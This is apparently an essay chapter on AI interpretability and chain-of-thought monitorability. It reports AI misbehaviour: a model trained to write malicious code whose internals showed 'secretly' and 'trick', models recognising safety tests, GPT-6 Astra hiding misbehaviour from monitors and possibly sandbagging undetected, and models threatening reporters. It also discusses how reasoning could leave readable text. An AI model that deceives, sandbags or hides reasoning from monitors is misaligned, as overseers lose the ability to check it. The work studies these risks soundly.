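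The third criterion is the weakest, because it relies on people failing to find an explanation. They might fail because the pattern mixes several ordinary concepts, or because nobody has yet thought of the right description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a representation with a clear effect could later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. Researchers can therefore use the criteria to identify a concept that people don't currently have, but not to show that people could never learn it. AlphaZero's concepts were also hard to put into words, but the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them.

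Researchers have not confirmed any xeno-representation so far. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. Their explanation is that researchers have mostly looked for concepts they already had. A common method is to collect examples that people have labelled, for instance as true or false, and search the network for a pattern that separates them. This can find only distinctions that somebody has thought to label. Other methods find patterns without labels, but researchers often judge them by whether the patterns make sense to people.

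The criticism is fair, so finding many human concepts in language models tells us little about what other concepts they have. But the lack of a confirmed case isn't evidence for xeno-representations either. We should expect language models to have many human concepts because they learn from human text, and it is unclear how many others they need.

If researchers did find such a pattern, an evaluator could still record when it was active and what usually followed, as a doctor can use a symptom as a warning sign before anyone knows its cause. She would find it harder to predict what the pattern would do in a new situation.

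### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest inventing new words for machine concepts, as people often do when they need to talk about an unfamiliar idea. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews and name it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them that it might not, and they could still use it in ordinary sentences.

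The researchers add a new word to a language model, with its own list of numbers, and put it in requests such as "give me a *w* answer". Each request is paired with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then adjust only the new word's numbers to make the preferred replies more likely. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

They first used this to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small language model from Google. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, the ordinary model never produced the right length in their test. It did so much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a new word. Gemma also usually said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Another new word, which meant something like "different from before", made its guesses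 much more varied.

Only one experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word to stand for the kind it scored highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The difference is modest, and people still have to work out from the answers what the word means. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest, and one "extremely not good" reply refused a request for a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds.

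A model can sometimes help explain a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word in a request moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and had a stronger model summarise its replies. To check the summaries, they used them in requests in place of the new words. This moved the answers 83% of the way on average, which is good evidence that the descriptions captured most of what the words did. Gemma's most common one-word synonyms moved the answers only 25% of the way.

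Gemma suggested a very odd synonym, "lack", for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models therefore shared an association that people don't have, although anyone can learn it in a few seconds. Both models come from Google, so they may have picked it up from similar training.

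People already had all seven concepts. A better test used a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, which people can't easily judge. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead. The researchers gained more control over Gemini's standard by using the word, but didn't learn from it what the standard was.

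The numbers that represent a new word work in only one network, so a successor with a different architecture would need its own. Developers could train these on the same examples and check whether the word changed the successor's answers in the same way.

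## Explaining a network from its internal workings

A researcher with a copy of a neural network can read every number inside it, change some of them and run it again. Interpretability research uses this access to explain a network's behaviour, such as why it gave a certain answer, from its internal states and computations. The researcher doesn't have to imagine what she would have done in its place. This research directly tests premise 1, which says that humans understand minds only by modelling them on their own, because a network may turn out to use a method that no person would.

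### Features, interventions and circuits

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts must share units. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognisable concept.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. They investigated in three steps:

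1. They trained a second network to reproduce what the model's units do, using 30 million replacement units of which only a few are active at a time. This makes each replacement unit, or feature, more likely to have a single meaning. They labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them. Some responded to Dallas, some to Texas, and others when the model was about to name a capital.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected the other features and the answer, dropped those that contributed little, and grouped the ones with similar meanings. The result was a circuit, in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". The model also used a shortcut to the answer at the same time.
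3. They changed the features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas", and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The replacement is better evidence than the suppression, because few changes would make the model name the capital of whichever state the researchers chose.

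Even here the explanation is incomplete, because the second network doesn't reproduce the first exactly and nobody can interpret the difference between them. The method also doesn't explain attention, the step that moves information between positions in the text, so it can show what the model did with the word "Dallas" but not why the model used that word.

### A complete account of one small network

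For a nearly complete explanation, we have to look at a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 whenever the total was 113 or more, so that 60 + 80 makes 27. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

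Inside the network, they found that almost everything repeated at regular intervals as the input numbers increased, as the height of a point on a turning wheel does. The network places each number on a circle. Its basic quantities are the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*, where *a* and *b* are the two inputs and *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency. Adding 1 to a number therefore moves it *k*/113 of the way round the circle. The network combines these quantities using two identities from school trigonometry:

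cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

Take 60 + 80 with a frequency of 14. The number 60 goes round the circle 60 × 14/113 times, which is seven full turns and another 156.1°. The number 80 makes nine full turns and another 328.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for the first angle, and 0.849 and −0.528 for the second, so

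cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = (−0.914 × 0.849) − (0.405 × −0.528) ≈ −0.56

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = (0.405 × 0.849) + (−0.914 × −0.528) ≈ 0.83.

These are the cosine and sine of 124.2°, the angle of 27 on the circle. The network carries no digits and never subtracts 113, because a full turn ends at the same point on the circle.

A single frequency does not reliably identify the correct answer. At frequency 14, the eight steps from the correct answer, 27, to the wrong answer, 35, make 112/113 of a full turn. The two therefore end up at almost the same point on the circle, and 35 scores 0.998 while 27 scores 1. The network separates them by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 27 scores 5 and 35 scores only about 1.4.

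Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed everything except those frequencies from its output scores, its measure of error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with simple formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The measure of error rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

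The explanation also revealed progress that an evaluator looking only at test results would have missed. The network first memorised its training examples, and it did badly on other sums for roughly 10,000 passes through the examples before improving suddenly. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been developing since about pass 1,400 and was in place well before the test results improved. But they could track these frequencies only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they still could not predict when the improvement would come.

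People do something similar when they work out what time it will be in five hours, but they don't add 60 and 80 by multiplying cosines. The researchers understood the network because they knew some trigonometry and could experiment on it. This shows that premise 1 is false as a general claim, although a network with one layer and one task is much simpler than any system that people would worry about.

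### Similar networks with different methods

Networks do not all learn this task the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add numbers modulo 59. One was a standard single-layer transformer, and the other was identical except that its attention stayed the same for every input. Both learned the task, and both arranged the numbers in circles.

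The standard transformer used the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network used what they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza, and the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza only needs something like an absolute value, which ordinary units calculate easily.

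The two methods make different errors. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle, so the Pizza method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The Pizza network uses several circles with different opposite pairs, which helps separate such sums. When the researchers left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got them all right.

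Someone who had read only the earlier study might find the circles in the second network and assume that it was another Clock. The Clock formula would seem to fit fairly well, since it accounts for about 75% of the variation in the network's output scores when the researchers isolate a single circle. The Pizza formula accounts for about 99%, but a researcher who didn't have it for comparison could easily attribute the remaining 25% to noise.

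The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* replies that these networks share one abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. This paper and Zhong and colleagues may both be right, since insertion sort and merge sort are also the same if described only as putting numbers in order. An evaluator needs whichever description predicts the network's mistakes, and for a network with few circles, that description must specify whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

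Multiplication gives a more encouraging example. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers looked for frequencies as they had for addition, they found all of them at once and no clear pattern, so the networks seemed to use a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this analysis used the wrong mathematics. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and 3⁵ is 5, the correct answer. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size made a few frequencies stand out again, because the network was turning multiplication into addition.

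Humans could see the pattern with the minds they already have, once they had a new idea. This is a good reason to be careful about calling something in a network incomprehensible, or counting it as a xeno-representation.

### Circuits in Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add without being trained solely for addition. When it calculates 36 + 59, it follows two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't use long addition or, as far as this analysis shows, a single formula.

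Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. But its approximate path looks unfamiliar, because a person doing long addition wouldn't estimate the total separately while working out the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit feature active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of references, it was active when the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. It would be hard to tell from the model's answers that it uses the same mechanism to date journals and to do arithmetic.

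In another study, the researchers asked a model to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had begun the second. Suppressing these features changed the last word of the second line. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model improvised the others or whether the features they had identified failed to capture the plan.

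These examples are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them an insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also say that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, though follow-up experiments can take longer. At an hour and a half each, 1,000 prompts would take one researcher about nine months and might produce 250 good explanations.

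Explaining a quarter of cases is impressive for a research tool, but much less useful to someone who has to approve a system. She can't assume that the other three-quarters resemble the ones she understands, since the method may work best on the simplest mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues think their method might happen to catch a safety problem but could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

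### Putting internal states into words

A natural language autoencoder is meant to save some of this labour by describing a network's internal state in ordinary English. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains its two parts. The first takes the list of numbers that makes up the state and writes a description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain most of the information in the state.

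But the information need not be in the *meaning* of the description. Training rewards the first part whenever the second reconstructs the numbers accurately, so training could in principle produce a private code between them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction goal doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the state. Developers prevent gibberish by starting with a model that already writes plausible descriptions and penalising it for drifting from fluent English, but a fluent description can still be misleading.

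One experiment shows how a description might score well without explaining much. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave the first part the states from 12 consecutive positions in a text, instead of the usual one, and had it write a description from which the second part could reconstruct the last state. The descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The complete system captured about 80% of the variation in that state, while a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text captured 64%.

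Much of the score could therefore come from quotation. The researchers don't consider this a major problem at present, because this version did no worse than the ordinary one on their other tests and better on one of them. That seems reasonable, but it depends on the other tests. From the reconstruction score alone, an evaluator can learn little about whether to believe what she reads.

Anthropic's researchers took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the internal state at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives each word a direction in the space of internal states, so they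 can describe any state by listing the words whose directions match it best. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

Usually no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The "J-space" consists of the states that can be made by combining a small number of them. It represents what the model is ready to output, whether or not it does. In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. The copied sentence showed no sign of citrus fruits, but "orange" was the top word in several layers. When they told it to calculate 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

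They then tested whether these patterns cause the model's answers. They asked it to think of a sport and name it, and it said "soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it said "rugby". To find out whether any other representation of a concept would work as well, they extracted a more general pattern of activity for each concept and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only 6% or 7% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside. Swapping the word directions succeeded 88% of the time.

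The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that when its researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities. So an evaluator who reads the J-space sees a small part of the network. It is probably the part she most needs if she is worried about deliberate plans, but she would still miss habits and automatic responses.

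The method has already found things that a model's answers concealed. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that had not appeared in the original test. This result is more useful than the sports and citrus fruit examples, because the model's original behaviour was misleading. In the malicious code case, however, the researchers already knew what kind of problem to look for.

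Both methods translate the network's states into human language, so they still partly rely on the human model that interpretability was meant to avoid. The lens can only show concepts that have a word, and in its basic form only those that fit in a single token. It will reveal little about a representation that has no human name.

### A test on a microprocessor

Nobody knows the complete explanation of Claude, so nobody can check how much of it these tools have found. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I computer. If these methods work, they should recover something like what an engineering student learns about the chip, such as how it fetches an instruction, decodes it and adds two stored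 numbers.

The researchers had an exact simulation of all 3,510 transistors and could record everything, about 1.5 gigabytes per simulated second. They used the start of three video games as "behaviours": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

First they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Each of those 385 does a small part of a general job, such as adding, that one game needed during start-up and another did not. A neuroscientist might conclude that some of them were *Donkey Kong* transistors, which would be wrong because none of them is specific to a game.

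They also looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a neuroscientist might look for brain cells that respond to light. They found a few with a strong and apparently meaningful response, but they knew from the design that none of the five they examined was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

A third method summarised the whole chip's activity as six patterns. Some matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but they didn't explain how the processor works. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but not the organisation that matters, and that more data wouldn't have helped.

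The result is a serious warning for anyone who labels a feature by what activates it, but it applies less to the best interpretability work. Jonas and Kording mention one standard for understanding a part, which is to describe it accurately enough that an artificial substitute could replace it. Nanda and colleagues met that standard when they replaced 433 units with formulas. The Dallas experiment also did more than disable a part, because replacing Texas with California produced the specific new answer expected from the circuit.

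Jonas and Kording thought their removal experiments would have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. The addition network did this, which is probably one reason its analysis succeeded. Claude is more like the chip running games. Jonas and Kording also recommended testing new methods on processors before trusting them on brains, and the same advice would suit developers of tools for language models.

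### Wrong labels and idle features

The microprocessor's brightness transistors illustrate a wider problem with labels. A common way to check a label is to see whether someone who knows only the label can predict when the feature will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. Suppose a feature responds to accented letters and a researcher labels it "French". Her predictions will be accurate on English and French texts, but she will wrongly expect the feature to be inactive on Spanish text with accented letters.

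Some features have accurate labels but hardly affect the network's output. The small addition network had a sixth frequency at its input that its later parts barely used. In the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles that were clearly visible in how it represented numbers. Those three alone gave the right answer only 16.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles alone. The researchers suspect that the extra circles helped the network early in training and were then left over. Someone who only looked for circles would have found six and overestimated how much three of them contributed.

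The standard reply to both problems is to intervene. Changing the supposed "French" feature would show what it affects, and removing a leftover circle would show that it does little. This works only if the researcher thinks of the right experiment. Interventions can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues say that, because of how they hold some internal values fixed, certain effects will match their circuit whether or not it is correct, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

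In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij raise a more fundamental objection to the idea of reverse engineering minds and brains. They distinguish reverse engineering a substance, as European alchemists did with Chinese porcelain, from reverse engineering a computer, as Soviet and Eastern Bloc engineers did with IBM's System/360. A copy of porcelain succeeds if it has the same properties, but two computers with similar structures may still compute differently. They accuse researchers who compare brains with artificial networks of confusing the two cases, and add that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of something that nobody engineered.

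The Clock and the Pizza strongly support Guest and colleagues' first point, because the two networks have the same circles but use different methods. The second point is harder to accept for artificial networks, since Nanda and colleagues worked out the addition network's algorithm even though nobody had designed it. Guest and colleagues are mainly concerned with human cognition, where researchers can't read and replace every number as they can in an artificial network.

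Researchers disagree about how far this success extends. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that researchers have discovered why models sometimes claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 (they treat the numbers as dates), but that nobody knows exactly why a language model makes the chess moves it does or why models have occasionally threatened reporters. Lindsey and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard their own method as a step toward a better one that will replace it. The J-space results suggest that tools are improving quickly, but they don't identify a circuit for the chess moves either. On present evidence, interpretability works well for confirming a specific suspicion about a large model but poorly for showing that there is nothing to find.

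### Tools for other architectures

All the language models in these studies are transformers. A system that redesigned itself might abandon that architecture, and alternatives already exist. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary at each step. A state-space model is similar but has a simpler update rule, which makes it easier to train on long texts.

The tools depend on the transformer to different degrees. Researchers can look for features in any network that represents its inputs as lists of numbers. The Jacobian lens needs only a calculation of how a small change inside the network affects later outputs, the same kind of calculation used to train almost every neural network. The lens might still produce nonsense when applied to another architecture. Even in Claude, its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

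Circuits are likely to be harder to trace in a recurrent network. Lindsey and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as fixed, but a recurrent network has none to copy. Researchers would have to trace how information persists in the running summary from one token to the next. This may be difficult because many facts may share the same numbers in that summary. Some researchers have made progress with small recurrent networks, and Lindsey and colleagues cite recent work on how such networks learn to plan in the puzzle game *Sokoban*.

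The modular addition task provides the clearest comparisons. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, to add numbers given as images. They followed Nanda and colleagues' analysis and again found repeating patterns that the network combined using the trigonometric identities. So the analysis still worked with pictures instead of symbols and a very different way of producing the answer, although it helped that the researchers knew what to look for.

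Zhong and colleagues' experiment is more like the situation an evaluator would face, because the change in architecture also changed the algorithm. Their second network has no adjustable attention, which makes it equivalent to a plain network of stacked layers. The old tools still found the circles in this network, even though the old explanation of how it worked was wrong. The researchers found a quick way to tell the two algorithms apart. In the Pizza algorithm, a small change to the first number's position affects the output in the same way as the same change to the second number's position, while in the Clock algorithm it generally doesn't. On a scale where 1 means the effects are identical, the network without adjustable attention scored 0.99 and the standard transformer scored 0.33.

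An evaluator could use checks of this kind on a successor. If she understands how the current system does something important, she can predict what else should be true of any system that does it the same way, and test those predictions on the successor before trusting the old explanation. If the changes are small, the tools may also work on the successor. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder trained on one model still works on versions of it that have had a little further training, with hardly any loss of reconstruction accuracy.

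When a check fails, she knows she no longer understands the system, which is better than being wrong without knowing it. But she would still have to find the new explanation, the successor's equivalent of the Pizza algorithm. If the system revises its architecture every few weeks, it might change again before she finishes.

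## Relying on the system's own account of its reasoning

If an evaluator can't work out a self-improving system's methods before it changes again, they could ask it to explain itself. People learn a lot about each other this way, although they are often wrong about their own reasons. In one experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. Language models make similar mistakes. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which is not how it had computed the sum.

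### Working notes and later explanations

Claude gave that explanation after its answer, so it can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may be part of the calculation. Someone multiplying 17 by 23 might write down 340 for 17 × 20 and 51 for 17 × 3, then add them to get 391. If someone else changes the 340 to 350 before she adds them, she will get 401, because she is calculating from her notes. But if she did the multiplication in her head and wrote the notes only for her teacher, changing them won't affect her answer.

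An account of reasoning is faithful if it gives the considerations and steps that produced the answer. Researchers can rarely compare an account with the whole computation, so they often change one thing and see whether the account reflects the change. For example, they might add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought gives only other reasons, it is unfaithful.

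Monitorability is a less demanding standard. A chain of thought can leave out most of how a model wrote a program and still reveal that it planned to cheat on the tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures this by asking a monitor, usually a second model, questions such as whether a hint influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model took, or whether its finished program cheats. The monitor's score is the share of cases with the behavior that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without the behavior that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores 0, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25.

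### A test of introspection

A model might also be able to report internal states it hasn't written down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's internal activity in response to a word and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing the word's concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking it whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The model had to report the thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

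Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice a thought. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found that the injection didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes.

These results make a positive report much more informative than a denial. If Lindsey injected a thought in half of all trials, a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. He could tell which reports were right because he had injected the thoughts himself. An evaluator who asks a system about its own plans doesn't already know the answer, so she would need interpretability tools to check what the system reports. The experiment also doesn't show what a model would report if its training had rewarded concealment.

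### Why language models reason in text

A chain of thought is more useful than an occasional correct report, because a language model may need the chain to solve hard problems. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Attention gives later positions access to the internal states of earlier ones, but information can only move up through the layers, so a long calculation eventually reaches the top layer and has to continue from the text. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing to devise. A model with 100 layers would have to write something down at least nine times to devise it.

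*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes readable reasoning as a lucky accident and a unique opportunity for safety. It adds that models have had difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when instructed to.

Models write notes because of the limit on layers. People can read these notes partly because models first learn to write from human text. Another reason, Pachocki explains, is that OpenAI chooses to reward the results of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Pachocki acknowledges that reading the chain of thought can't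 expose a harmful tendency that doesn't depend on written reasoning.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a network has four layers and goes through the middle two three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. It stores four layers of weights but does eight layers of processing, without producing any text in between. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026, runs all 22 of its layers twice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, points out that this takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers, but much less memory for the weights. Looped transformers date from at least 2018.

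Looping differs somewhat from adding layers. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how many facts a model could store. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory, and a new Transformer ...* reports that a 12-layer model that could repeat each layer up to three times did 6.4% better on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model using the same amount of computation.

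For monitoring, the total number of layers a token passes through matters more than whether any of them repeat. A model that makes two passes through 100 layers would still need notes for the imaginary plot, but with ten passes it could finish the plot without any. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes a 2025 research model trained with 1 to 64 repetitions of its central block. Raschka notes that Huginn can still write a chain of thought.

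A network that also carried its final internal state from one token to the next would have no fixed limit. Its text could then be about something else while the calculation continued in that state. Raschka describes an August 2026 experiment of this kind on a model with about a billion weights. The model's written reasoning became shorter without any loss of accuracy on a mathematics test, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The researchers didn't establish whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

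### GPT-6 Astra's architecture

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the news site *The Information* had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that this alarmed safety researchers, who feared a move towards "neuralese", meaning reasoning in internal states that people can't read.

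Pachocki replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". As Hashim observes, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, though he did not confirm it either.

Some press coverage went further than this evidence allows. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, presents the looped design as fact and writes that the only readable output of such a model is its final answer. That can't be true of Astra, since OpenAI has published long analyses of its chains of thought. But several experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might use many more loops.

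Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but that looping needn't hide reasoning, because it is much like making the network bigger. He also argues that shorter reasoning may just mean that a model makes fewer mistakes, comparing a capable model to a well-prepared student who needs less notepaper in an exam. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, writes about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and he doubts that the difference makes Sol much less interpretable.

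Raschka is probably right that looping isn't special, but his comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because a teacher who has to find out how a student got the answer will learn less from shorter notes, however good the student is. Pachocki's figure compares Astra with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol, its immediate predecessor.

### The decline in monitorability

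In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decline in monitorability. Monitors given the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether or not they were also given the model's actions. Monitors given only the actions did better with Astra.

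Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, though not on every test. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared unrelated to that change. Hints can reveal this kind of unfaithful reasoning.

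OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured two abilities that could make a model's chain of thought less trustworthy. One is the ability to control the chain of thought, which they tested by giving models harmless instructions about its style or content. The other is the ability to solve problems without it. AISI expressed this second ability as the time humans need for competition mathematics problems that a model solves half the time with no written reasoning.

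| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI warns that the last figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. Even so, an increase of more than eight times is large, and it changes what an evaluator can learn from written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to think about anything except a trivia question, the model described a quiet room and still gave the right answer, so those words can't have contained the reasoning behind the answer.

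In other tests, Astra was told to hide misbehaviour, and it sometimes escaped detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test. This is a serious problem for evaluators, who base much of what they believe about a system on test scores. OpenAI released Astra partly because, in other evaluations, the model had respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol.

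The results were more encouraging on tasks that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to do such tasks secretly, a monitor that saw everything always detected it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside ordinary text. Written reasoning therefore still seems informative on tasks where a model needs it, but Astra needs it for fewer tasks than Sol did.

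### Causes of the decline

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can no longer rely as much on chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of these. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better training on text has made them much more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning.

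None of these requires a new architecture. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's increased control over its chain of thought, which grew especially during reinforcement learning. But this leaves open whether the architecture made Astra better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

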